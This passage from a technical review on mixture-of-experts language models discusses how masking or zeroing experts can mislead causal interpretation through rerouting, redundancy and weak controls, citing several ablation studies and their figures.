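The evidence for self-repair is only suggestive. While studying how OLMoE completes sentences with the right name, Li and colleagues noticed an attention head that might be a backup for others, but they did not test it by removing the others. Engmann and colleagues found that zeroing the highest-weighted expert in OLMoE's last layer raised the loss by 0.082 nats on average, compared with at most 0.029 in the earlier layers they tested. Self-repair would produce this pattern, because no later layer can compensate for an ablation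 in the last one. The pattern would also appear if early experts contribute less to predicting the next token, or if other experts in the same layer duplicate their work.

### Experts with limited capacity

So far, an expert could process any number of tokens. Some systems instead give each expert a fixed number of slots per batch, to keep the load even across processors. A common rule is

capacity = c × k × (tokens in the batch) / N

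where c is a safety margin slightly above one. With 64 tokens, 8 experts, k = 1 and c = 1.25, each expert has 10 slots. Suppose expert 5 already has 7 tokens and a mask on expert 3 redirects 5 more to it. Two of the 12 do not fit. The layer drops them, meaning that they pass through with no expert output at all.

The dropped tokens may not be ones that used expert 3. If the system fills slots in order of position, two of expert 5's original tokens may be dropped because they come late in the batch. In another batch, where expert 5 starts with only 4 tokens, nothing overflows. The measured effect of the mask on one prompt therefore depends on which other prompts share its batch.

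*Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the usual token-choice routing with expert-choice routing, which also depends on the batch. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens up to a fixed budget, so a token may get several experts or none. Masking an expert under this scheme does not automatically give its tokens a replacement expert.

Most current open models avoid overflow. OLMoE's training dropped no tokens, and DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3 drops none in training or inference. The standard Hugging Face and vLLM code for OLMoE and Qwen3 runs each expert on every token assigned to it. An experimenter using other software, especially training code, can check whether capacity is affecting the result by running the same masked prompt alone and in a crowded batch.

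## How rerouting can mislead the interpretation

"The effect of removing expert e" can refer to several numbers, depending on how much of the model's routing can change in response. Router masking measures one of them, but claims about what an expert does usually concern another. If the two differ, masking can make an expert look irrelevant when it is important, or the reverse.

### Three effects of removing an expert

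Let the damage be the intact model's score minus its score after the intervention, so that a positive number means harm.

| Effect | Selection in e's layer | Selection in later layers | Intervention | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total effect | Free | Free | Router masking | How much worse does the model do when it cannot use e? |
| Output effect | Fixed | Free | Expert zeroing | How much does e's output matter while the rest of its layer works as before? |
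| Fixed-route effect | Fixed | Fixed | Expert zeroing, with the intact run's selections forced on later layers | How much does e's output matter if the same experts process the token all the way through? |

All three are causal effects. An engineer who plans to delete e needs the total effect, because the model will also reroute tokens once e is gone. A researcher who writes that e supplies a fact or a skill is making a claim about the output effect.

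Subtracting one measured effect from another shows how much each kind of rerouting contributes. The total effect minus the output effect is the harm or benefit from the replacement and the reweighting, including everything they cause later. The output effect minus the fixed-route effect is the part due to downstream rerouting. This second difference can change if the experimenter masks e instead of zeroing it, because the later layers then respond to a different vector. All three effects still include self-repair by later components.

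If the target experts are in several layers, zeroing alone doesn't keep the selection fixed at all of those layers. Zeroing the first expert changes the vector that the next target layer receives, so that layer's router may select different experts. Estimating the output effect of the whole set requires forcing the original selection at every target layer.

### A replacement that does the same work

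Suppose expert A adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer. Expert B is idle on this token but would add 2.8 if the router selected it. Both figures include the gate weights. For simplicity, suppose also that the other selected experts keep the same gate weights when A is masked, and that later layers pass the sum on unchanged.

Zeroing expert A's output lowers the correct answer's logit lead over a rival answer by 3. Masking A lowers it by only 0.2, because the router selects expert B instead, and B adds back 2.8. Zeroing therefore divides the odds of the correct answer against the rival by about 20, while masking divides them by about 1.2. If the lead was originally 2, the masked model still answers correctly and the zeroed model doesn't, so a test that counts right answers would show no damage from masking.

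If expert A adds a and its replacement adds b, the damage from masking A is a − b. Masking the same expert can therefore produce very different results depending on which expert replaces it.

| Replacement adds | Damage from masking A | Damage from zeroing A | Tempting misreading of the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 3 | A hardly contributes (false null) |
| −1 | 4 | 3 | A contributes 4 (exaggerated effect) |
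| 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 | A was getting in the way (apparent improvement) |

If the replacement subtracts 1, it causes a quarter of the damage. In the extreme case where A contributes nothing and the replacement still subtracts 1, masking A lowers the total by 1, which makes A look useful. In a real layer, reweighting the surviving experts affects the sum in the same way as b and can raise or lower the result.

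### Redundant causes

The false null is an instance of an older problem in the philosophy of causation, which Mueller (2024) applies to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. An ablation treats C as a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the test finds no cause. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown.

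Experts A and B are a case of preemption, because top-k selection gives A the slot and keeps B idle. Mueller expects an ordinary ablation to find the active cause in such a case and miss only the backup. Zeroing does this, finding A but not B. Router masking can miss both experts. It can miss A because masking A also brings in B, and it can miss B because masking an unselected expert has little or no effect.

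Zeroing can also miss an expert's contribution when the effect is overdetermined. Suppose the router selects A and C together, each adds 3, and a later layer passes on at most 3 in total. That total stays at 3 if either expert is zeroed and falls to 0 only if both are. Such redundancy may be one reason Engmann and colleagues could zero most of the active experts in OLMoE's earlier layers with little loss in performance. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

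Mueller recommends testing combinations of components, and both ablating a component where it is active and activating it where it is normally inactive. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, ablated and activated experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and got opposite results. For each layer, they found the expert that most often ranked first on a set of Chinese religion words. They added 8 to those experts' router logits in layers 16 to 31 while the model continued neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as when random experts got the same boost.

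They also tried the reverse, removing one such expert at one layer on prompts where the router had selected it without any boost. The probability of religion words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than after removing a matched expert (95 percent interval for the change, −0.62 to 0.04). They suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

That would make the null result false, but it could also be true, because a single expert with an ordinary weight may not contribute much. The boost covered 16 layers and the removal only one. The boost also raised the target's gate weight to about 0.96, whereas an expert that naturally ranks first has about 0.42. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42 before the layer rescaled it, religion words were still 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

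### Facts lost with about 20 experts

In their study of multilingual factual recall, Bandarkar and colleagues chose which sets of experts to mask separately for each fact, and found much larger effects. They used 783 questions about obscure facts from three collections, translated into 12, 31 or 42 languages.

For each question in each language, they averaged every expert's gate weight over all tokens of the prompt and answer, then subtracted the expert's usual weight in that language. They compared these adjusted weights between languages with right answers and languages with wrong answers, using a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares ranks. An expert qualified if its adjusted weights were significantly higher in the languages with right answers (p ≤ 0.05) and the medians differed by at least 0.005 in Qwen3-30B-A3B or 0.01 in GLM-4.5-Air. They also excluded the roughly 5 percent of experts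 that had very high weights on many questions.

The method found experts for 381 questions in GLM-4.5-Air, with an average of 20.4 of the model's 5,760 experts per question, and for 325 questions in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with an average of 16.7. Besides the random baseline, Bandarkar and colleagues also masked the experts found for a different question as a second baseline. The table gives the percentage of right answers that became wrong and of wrong answers that became right.

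| Masked experts | GLM, right to wrong | GLM, wrong to right | Qwen3, right to wrong | Qwen3, wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found for this question | 48.0 | 3.9 | 35.5 | 3.4 |
| Found for another question | 7.3 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Random, same number | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

GLM-4.5-Air lost the ability to answer 69 of the 381 questions correctly in any language, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost it for 38 of the 325 questions.

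This is strong evidence of a total effect that is specific to the question. Masking another question's experts did only slightly more damage than masking random ones, but it would have done far more if the experts served factual questions in general. Bandarkar and colleagues leave open whether the experts store the fact or carry out a step in retrieving it.

The results don't show how much of the damage comes from the missing outputs and how much from the replacements. The random baseline is a weak control for replacement damage because masking random experts causes few replacements. The router in Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts, so a random expert has on average a 1 in 16 chance of being selected for a token, and masking 17 of them causes about one replacement per token in the whole model. The experts found for a question have above-average weight on that question, so masking them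 probably causes more replacements. Zeroing the same experts would show how much of the 35.5 percent remains without replacements.

### Do new right answers reveal alternative routes?

Under the mask, GLM-4.5-Air lost 48.0 percent of its originally right answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 35.5 percent. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that many of the surviving answers are false nulls, because wrong answers became right at a rate higher than the roughly 2 percent they attribute to variation between runs. They infer that masking a question's usual route sometimes sends the model along another route that reaches the answer. If so, the same must happen on questions the model already answered correctly, where the score would not show it, and the loss rates could greatly understate the experts' importance.

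The baselines don't support that inference. If blocking the usual route to a fact opened up a different one, masking the question's own experts should produce more gains than masking unrelated experts. In GLM-4.5-Air, the rate of gains was 3.9 percent with the question's own experts masked, 3.8 percent with another question's and 3.9 percent with random ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking another question's experts produced the most gains.

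A simpler explanation is that any small disturbance changes a few answers in each direction. Random masking turned 5.0 percent of GLM-4.5-Air's right answers wrong and 3.9 percent of its wrong answers right. Disabling random experts may well disturb the model more than rerunning it does, which would explain why these rates exceed 2 percent.

The equal rates aren't evidence against alternative routes either. A gain can occur only in a language where the model originally failed, and the method selected experts that have less weight in those languages. Masking them there removes little, so the rate of gains should be close to the random baseline whether or not other routes exist.

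The model may therefore still have backup experts in the languages where it succeeds. Bandarkar and colleagues found that masking was much less effective on questions that the model had answered correctly in more than 80 percent of languages. They speculate that such knowledge is more robust. But the statistical test had few failures to compare against on these questions, so it may have picked out the wrong experts. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could mask the replacement experts as well and check whether the answers that survived the first masking now fail.

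### Replacements that improve the prediction

A replacement may not be worse than the expert it replaces, even though the router ranked it lower. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the router's choices are the best ones. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve difficult problems from the MATH benchmark and kept solutions with correct final answers. At each token of a solution, they took the 32 highest-scoring experts in the last layer and used random noise to draw 32 alternative sets of eight. They ran each set in place of the router's choice, with recomputed gate weights, and recorded the probability of the solution's next token.

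They grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets: confident (above 0.9), ambiguous (0.5 to 0.9) and fragile (0.5 or less).

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of the 33 sets | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Mean probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Mean probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

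On fragile tokens, the router's choice came first less often than the roughly 3 percent expected if all 33 sets were equally good. The same model, using the same number of experts, could have given the next token a probability 20.4 percentage points higher.

That gap overstates what a replacement is likely to achieve, because it comes from picking the best of many expert sets after seeing the answer. The average alternative is a better guide to what happens under a mask. Yoon and colleagues found that the probability under the router's choice stayed close to the average over the alternatives, for both easy and hard tokens. Changing the experts on a hard token helped in some cases and hurt in others, with little average effect. Masking one expert is also a smaller change than most of these alternatives, since it swaps in only the next-ranked expert.

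The pattern appears in several layers and models. On fragile tokens, the best set raised the probability by 11.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B's first layer and by 12.8 points in a middle layer. The gains in the last layer were 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Yoon and colleagues trace this to how routers learn. Training computes the loss only for the experts that ran. The gradient of that loss with respect to an unselected expert's score is zero, so training never measures whether that expert would have done better on the token. The extra training terms that spread tokens evenly across experts don't provide this comparison either, because they depend on overall usage, not on the loss another expert would have produced.

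Retraining only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 percent of the parameters, tested whether a router could learn to find the better sets of experts. Afterwards, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b both solved slightly more competition problems at most of the attempt limits tested. This shows that a router can make at least some of the better choices without knowing the next token in advance.

Masking a useful expert can still raise the score if the replacement's output is more useful, so a higher score is not evidence that the masked expert was harmful. If zeroing the expert's output also raises the score, that output was probably harmful. If zeroing lowers the score, the gain from masking came from the replacement.

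### Logging selections and zeroing the same expert

The easiest safeguard is to record which experts the router selects with and without the mask. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) requires a basic check that masked experts receive no selections. For every token that lost the target expert, the log should also list the replacement expert and its gate weight, along with the changes in later layers.

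A log of which experts replace the masked target is most useful for interpreting a null result. If one expert B replaces the target on most tokens, B is a candidate backup. But the log records only which experts the router selected, so it cannot show that B compensated for the target.

Zeroing the same expert on the same prompts comes closer to an answer.

| Damage from zeroing | Damage from masking | Likely explanation |
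| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Large | The expert contributes, and the next-ranked expert is no substitute |
| Large | Small | The expert contributes, and the replacement or the reweighting makes up for the loss |
| Small | Large | The replacement or the reweighting does the harm |
| Small | Small | The expert adds little on these prompts, or other components duplicate or repair its work |

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* includes a zeroing example in which the researchers set the weights of one heavily used expert to zero for the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". The probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6 to 3.9 percent. No other expert took the slot, so the change began with the loss of this expert's output. The result doesn't show whether the model could do without the expert if the router could select another.

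Cheng and colleagues found zeroing harsher than masking in some models and gentler in others, so zeroing is not a neutral reference point. A difference between the two methods for one expert is more informative if other experts in the same layer don't show the same difference.

### Masking the replacements too

If a backup hides the target's contribution, removing both should expose it. In the earlier example with experts A and B, suppose that the expert ranked after B adds nothing. Masking A alone worsens the metric by 0.2, masking B alone doesn't worsen it, and masking both worsens it by 3. Removing B therefore worsens the metric by 2.8 when A is already masked, but not at all when A is present.

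Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this comparison into a score. For a removed set S and a candidate u,

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is gone − effect of removing u when S is present

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. They prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in every measurement made on one component at a time in the intact model. Only removing S tells them apart.

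They tested the score on attention heads in GPT-2 small, a dense model, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Three heads are mainly responsible for producing the name, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads reduced the correct name's 2.57-logit lead over its competitor by only 0.28 logits. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The score separated the backups from other heads with an ROC-AUC of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Starting from three other heads whose removal did similar damage gave about 0.40, so the method depends on finding the right components first.

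Nobody appears to have applied this score to experts. One difficulty is that the router always fills the slot left by a masked expert. Masking B brings in a third expert, masking the third brings in a fourth, and each replacement ranks lower than the last. B may also be necessary in its own right on other tokens, so the comparison must include masking B alone.

An alternative is to mask expert A and also zero the output of its replacement, only at tokens where the mask removed A from the selected experts. The other selected experts keep the weights they have under the mask. Comparing this with ordinary masking separates the effect of the replacement's output from the effect of reweighting, which comparing masking with zeroing A alone cannot do.

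### Replaying the original selections

To estimate the fixed-route effect, the experimenter records the experts selected in the intact run and forces the same selections in the ablated run. Researchers already use this technique, called routing replay, when training mixture-of-experts models by reinforcement learning. The model being trained may select different experts from the version that generated a text, so researchers reuse the recorded selections to keep the two comparable.

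Replay can fix which experts are used without fixing their gate weights. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses a version that keeps the recorded set of experts but recomputes the weights from the current logits. If a later layer selects two experts with logits 2 and 1, and the ablation reverses those logits, the replayed set stays the same but the weights change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.27 and 0.73. Much of the routing disturbance therefore remains, unless the weights are replayed too. Experimenters should state which version they used, because the two estimate different effects.

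The replay also has to cover earlier tokens, because their stored keys and values depend on the experts the router selected for them (*PR2*, 2026).

Replay works only on a fixed text, because the intact model has no recorded selection for a word it never processed. It also makes experts in later layers process vectors that the routers would have sent to other experts. The fixed-route effect is useful for tracing how damage spreads, but the model doesn't run with fixed routes in normal use.

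### Restoring an expert's contribution

The remedies so far all remove something. Causal tracing instead damages the input, restores one internal component from an undamaged run, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi et al., 2026) extends this method to single experts.

They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the logit of the true answer (Virginia) minus that of a false one (Milan). Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens reduced this difference. They then restored the clean output of one mixture-of-experts layer at the last position of the prompt and measured how much of the difference recovered. They chose the most promising layer and expert using 128 facts and tested that choice on 128 others.

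To restore a single expert e, they computed its contribution c_e, which is the layer's output minus the output with e zeroed. They added the difference between the clean and noisy contributions to the layer's output in the noisy run:

δ_e = c_e(clean) − c_e(noisy)

In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring all of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901 on average. Restoring only expert 69 raised it by 0.463, or 51.4 percent as much, compared with about 0.06 for other experts selected on the same prompt. Expert 69 kept its advantage over an expert with a similar gate weight when Lu and colleagues scaled both vectors to the same length. The content of the contribution also mattered, since restoring expert 69's contribution from a different fact changed the logit difference by −0.032.

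In Mixtral-8x7B, by contrast, the best candidate in layer 19 recovered only 0.099, less than the other expert selected with it. Restoring both selected experts recovered 0.303 more on average than restoring other pairs from the layer. The effect there comes from the pair, so it would be wrong to attribute it to either expert alone.

This design can find expert A in the toy case even though B could replace it, because the router cannot bring B in. It also avoids a problem with promoting an expert by raising its router logit. Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried promoting the experts they had found in all languages, but this did not help. They reason that a promoted expert still processes the failing run's vector, which may lack the information it needs. Restoring a contribution instead supplies the output the expert computed from a good input.

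Restoring an expert's output misses whatever the expert contributes equally in the clean and noisy runs, so the result depends on the kind of damage. Lu and colleagues intervened only at the last position of the prompt, and restoring expert 69 never made the true answer the model's top choice. A successful restoration also doesn't show that the model needs the expert. Restoring expert 69 can recover half of the layer's effect, yet masking it might do little harm if the expert that replaces it computes something similar.

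## Choosing which experts to mask and what to compare them with

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and masking them one at a time on a full set of prompts would take thousands of runs. Researchers therefore pick candidates using a statistic that is quick to compute from the unmodified model. They then mask the candidates and compare the damage with that from masking other experts. The choice of statistic and the choice of comparison experts both affect what the result means.

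### Statistics for picking candidates

Most of the statistics come from pruning research. Selection frequency is the share of tokens for which the router selects the expert. Mean gate weight is the expert's average weight on those tokens, and activation norm is the average length of its output vector on them, before gate weighting. The pruning score REAP multiplies the gate weight by the output length at each token and averages the products. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) notes that this helps keep experts that the router seldom selects but that contribute a lot when selected. Fayyaz and colleagues instead subtract an expert's selection rate on one set of prompts from its rate on a contrasting set.

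These statistics can lead a researcher to choose entirely different experts. Suppose the researcher is looking for arithmetic experts, and each expert's gate weight and output length are the same on every token.

| Expert | Selected on arithmetic | Selected on prose | Gate weight | Output length | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
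| C | 15% | 5% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Expert A ranks first by selection frequency, but the router selects it just as often on prose. Expert B ranks first by gate weight, activation norm and their product, and C ranks first by the difference in selection rates. Ranking by the ratio of rates would also put B first, because its rate is twenty times higher on arithmetic than on prose, even though the router selects it on only one arithmetic token in 50.

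Fayyaz and colleagues prefer the difference to the log-odds ratio because a rise from 1 selection to 50 gives a huge ratio but may be noise. They compared the two on Qwen3-30B-A3B with questions about passages containing altered facts, where the intact model's answers followed the passage 81 percent of the time. Disabling the top 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 experts by difference raised this to 86, 93, 97 and 97 percent. With experts chosen by log-odds ratio, the figures were 84, 84, 82 and 78 percent. Masking an expert has little effect if the router rarely selects it, which probably explains why choosing by log-odds ratio achieved so little.

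### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

If an experimenter masks each of the 128 experts in a layer on the same prompts and none has a real effect, the largest measured effect will still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero, because it is the largest of 128 noisy estimates. Measuring that expert's effect again on new prompts removes this bias.

Picking candidates by a routing statistic is safer, because the choice doesn't use the outcome of the ablation. But a search through 6,144 experts with a threshold of p ≤ 0.05 would still return about 300 by chance. The search can also select experts because they respond to a name or format that happens to recur in the prompts.

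*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a mask whose effect shrank on new prompts. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in a loop when they write a list. In the 26B mixture-of-experts version, the researchers ranked experts by how much their routing probability changed once a loop began, and settled on masking three of the 3,840. On the prompts used in the search, the number of outputs that looped fell from 6 to 2 out of 64. On held-out prompts, it fell from 9 to 6 out of 96. The 95 percent interval for that reduction ran from −3.1 to 9.4 percentage points, and the result was within the range of five matched random masks. Four of the six held-out prompts were paraphrases of the search prompts, so most of the test didn't involve a new task.

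Similarly, an edit to a single neuron in a smaller Gemma model eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 outputs used to choose the edit, but on held-out prompts it stopped five loops and started three new ones.

Lu and colleagues, who restored experts' contributions instead of masking them, took more precautions. They split their facts into a discovery half and a validation half, and considered only experts that the router selected on at least 64 of the 128 discovery facts, so that one or two lucky cases could not decide the choice. They then repeated the selection with every combination of five splits and five thresholds. Expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B was chosen all 25 times. It was also chosen when they withheld whole types of fact, such as citizenship, from the selection. In Mixtral-8x7B the choice of layer was less clear, because layer 19 did best on the discovery facts but layer 21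 did slightly better on the validation facts.

Choosing the number of experts to mask can also overfit the data. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend trying several numbers and weighing task performance against fluency. A benchmark used for that search can no longer serve as an independent test.

### Do the statistics predict damage?

In the most direct test, Engmann and colleagues zeroed the active experts that a statistic ranked highest and lowest for a token. Because they zeroed experts instead of masking them, no replacement experts or reweighting affected the results. They tested four statistics (selection frequency, activation norm, mean gate weight and the standard deviation of the activation) on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

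The effect size d is the average difference between the two changes in loss, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across token positions. Because each model had 20 combinations of statistic and layer, an effect had to reach p < 0.0025 in a t-test. It also had to hold in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

None of the 60 combinations passed. The table summarizes the published effects over the 15 layers. The last row gives a comparison that ranks experts by their gate weight on the tested token.

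| Ranking | Range of d | Average d | Layers with d above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection frequency | −0.13 to 0.16 | 0.03 | 10 of 15 |
| Activation norm | −0.10 to 0.16 | 0.06 | 14 of 15 |
| Mean gate weight | −0.10 to 0.13 | 0.01 | 8 of 15 |
| Standard deviation of activation | −0.10 to 0.22 | 0.06 | 12 of 15 |
| Gate weight on this token | −0.11 to 0.23 | 0.08 | 13 of 15 |

Engmann and colleagues say that the signs are inconsistent, as they would be if there were no effect. That fits mean gate weight but not activation norm, which has a positive effect in 14 of 15 layers. If the 15 tests were independent, a split at least as uneven as this would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The evidence is weaker than that, because the tests may not be fully independent and activation norm has the most uneven split of four statistics. Experts with larger activation norms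 may really tend to matter more, but an effect of 0.06 standard deviations is far too small to guide the choice of an expert.

Engmann and colleagues treat gate weight in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013) as the one genuine signal, and as proof that their test could detect one. But the standard deviation of the activation in Qwen1.5's last layer had nearly the same effect (d = 0.222, p = 0.002), and they dismissed it because the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.036. The Wilcoxon test for the OLMoE result gave p = 0.019, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 for that set of five tests, so the same rule should exclude the OLMoE result.

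The intervals are wide enough to include small effects. With 200 positions per combination and a threshold of 0.0025, a true effect of 0.2 would reach significance only about 40 percent of the time, and an effect would have to be nearly 0.28 to do so 80 percent of the time. The experiment therefore rules out a strong relationship between these statistics and the damage at a single token, but not a weak one. Engmann and colleagues likewise claim only that they found no reliably positive effect.

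Their test also compares only experts that the router has already selected for the token, so it leaves out the main use of selection frequency. Suppose masking either of two experts raises the loss by 0.02 nats on each token that uses it, and the router selects one on 20 percent of tokens and the other on 1 percent. Averaged over a whole text, masking the first raises the loss by 0.004 nats per token and masking the second raises it by 0.0002. Frequency predicts the total damage here, but not which expert matters more on a token that uses both.

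This may be why frequency does well in *UMoE* (2026), which pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B, refilled the empty slots with new experts derived from the remaining ones and trained the model on mathematics. Choosing experts by frequency raised the average mathematics score by 4.78 points over ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.54 for activation norm and 5.16 for REAP. Because the model was trained after pruning, these results are weak evidence about ablation. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) removed individual experts and measured the loss directly. Removing some frequently selected experts hardly changed the loss, and removing others lowered it. Frequency therefore helps avoid masking idle experts but ranks the busy ones poorly.

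Gate weight has a similar limit. In Qwen1.5, Engmann and colleagues found that zeroing experts with larger gate weights changed the layer's output more, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74. But a larger change in the output doesn't reliably make the prediction worse.

### Null results in redundant layers

Engmann and colleagues also zeroed several experts at once in OLMoE, starting with the one with the highest gate weight. They did this at 500 token positions in each of six layers. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats, for four of the layers.

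| Active experts zeroed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

The increase in loss was very uneven across tokens. With seven experts zeroed, the median increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, including layer 15, the last. But on the worst-affected 5 percent of tokens in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.63 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of 14 or more. Those tokens alone account for at least 0.13 nats of the average increase of 0.431. In the other layers, the threshold for the worst 5 percent was 0.71 nats or less, and an increase of 0.71 nats roughly halves the probability.

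A null result for one expert in layer 7 is therefore weak evidence about what that expert does. Seven of the eight active experts there together make almost no difference on average, so masking nearly any expert would look harmless. Engmann and colleagues think this is why pruning methods with very different criteria all seem to work.

Before interpreting a null result, an experimenter can zero all the active experts in the layer on the same prompts. If the score hardly moves, the experiment cannot distinguish important experts from unimportant ones in that layer, whereas a sharp drop makes a null result for one expert more informative. Because the damage can fall on a small fraction of tokens, it also helps to decide in advance which tokens should depend on the expert, such as the digits of an answer, and to report the upper percentiles of the damage along with the mean.

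Probability can hide the effect of removing an expert when the intact model already gives the correct answer a probability near 100 percent. Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B on prompts about clock times, where the intact model's probability for the correct answer was 99.98 percent. Even if a removal cut that answer's lead by 3 logits, its probability would fall only to about 99.6 percent. A difference in logits would show that loss clearly.

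These results come from models that use between 6.7 and 12.5 percent of their experts per token. Mixtral-8x7B uses 25 percent and may be less redundant. Results from zeroing experts in a single layer also do not imply that masking experts across many layers would be harmless.

### What different controls rule out

Even a large drop in the score needs a comparison. Each of these controls addresses a different alternative explanation.

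| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random experts, same number | The model breaks whenever this many experts are missing | The targets may simply be busier |
| Activity-matched experts | Losing any equally busy expert does the same damage | The targets may serve many tasks |
| Experts found for a different question | The search finds experts that matter for all such questions | The damage may come from the replacements |
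| Increasing numbers of experts | The effect depends on one arbitrary cutoff | Other experts might show the same curve |
| A model with known structure | The method can't find specialized experts even where they exist | Other models may respond differently |

The size-matched random control is the most common control and the easiest to misread. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router selects a random expert for only 1 token in 16 on average, but it usually selects the candidate experts much more often on the test prompts. Masking the candidates therefore changes the computation for more tokens, which could by itself explain why it does more damage than masking random experts.

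A single random draw can also do more damage than is typical. A random set of 500 experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B has about a 22 percent chance of including at least one of its three super experts, whose loss damages the whole model. Several draws give a better idea of the range of damage.

An activity-matched control masks other experts in the same layer that the router selects about as often and gives about as much gate weight. Masking either set brings in about as many replacements, so any remaining difference between their effects is harder to attribute to rerouting in general. The experts have to be matched on the test prompts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* compared the 64 busiest of the 256 experts in a layer on Wikipedia text with the 64 busiest on code. The two sets overlapped by 16.4 percent, less than the 25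 percent expected by chance. Experts matched for activity on Wikipedia could therefore be nearly idle on a programming test.

The choice of control experts can change the apparent size of an effect considerably. When Athmaram and colleagues boosted experts associated with religion, the words on one list of religion words became 7.1 times as probable as when they boosted random experts. The ratio was 3.7 against experts with a similar selection frequency and 6.6 against experts with a similar output length. On a second list of religion words, the corresponding ratios were 12.4, 7.4 and 1.5. No single kind of matching is always the strictest, since matching frequency gave the smallest ratio on the first list and matching output length gave the smallest on the second.

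The removal tests also used matched controls. On 42 prompts, removing one religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing an expert with a similar output length. The interval for this difference includes zero, running from −0.43 to 0.24, where negative values mean a larger drop for the religion expert.

Comparing the chosen experts with experts found for a different question or concept tests whether the search method finds something specific. Bandarkar and colleagues made this comparison by masking experts found for another question. In Athmaram and colleagues' boosting experiments, the same kind of check showed that a label was wrong, because boosting the experts picked for nature made religion words more likely and nature words less likely. A comparison with random experts on nature words alone would have shown that the label failed,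 but not that the experts were promoting religion words.

### One targeted expert against one random expert

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* tests suppression in a small model with about 80 million parameters, 8 layers and 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes along another. The researchers labelled experts by the words their outputs make more likely, then blocked one expert at a time on prompts related to its label. As a control, they blocked one random expert, which looks like an unusually clean comparison.

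They measured how much the mask changed the probability of words in the category. They also measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the mask, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Category | Change with target blocked | Change with random expert blocked | KL divergence, target | KL divergence, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
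| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% | 0.139 | 0.000 |
| Geography | −23.2% | 0.0% | 0.512 | 0.000 |
| Cardinal numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Discourse (such as "moreover") | −0.4% | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

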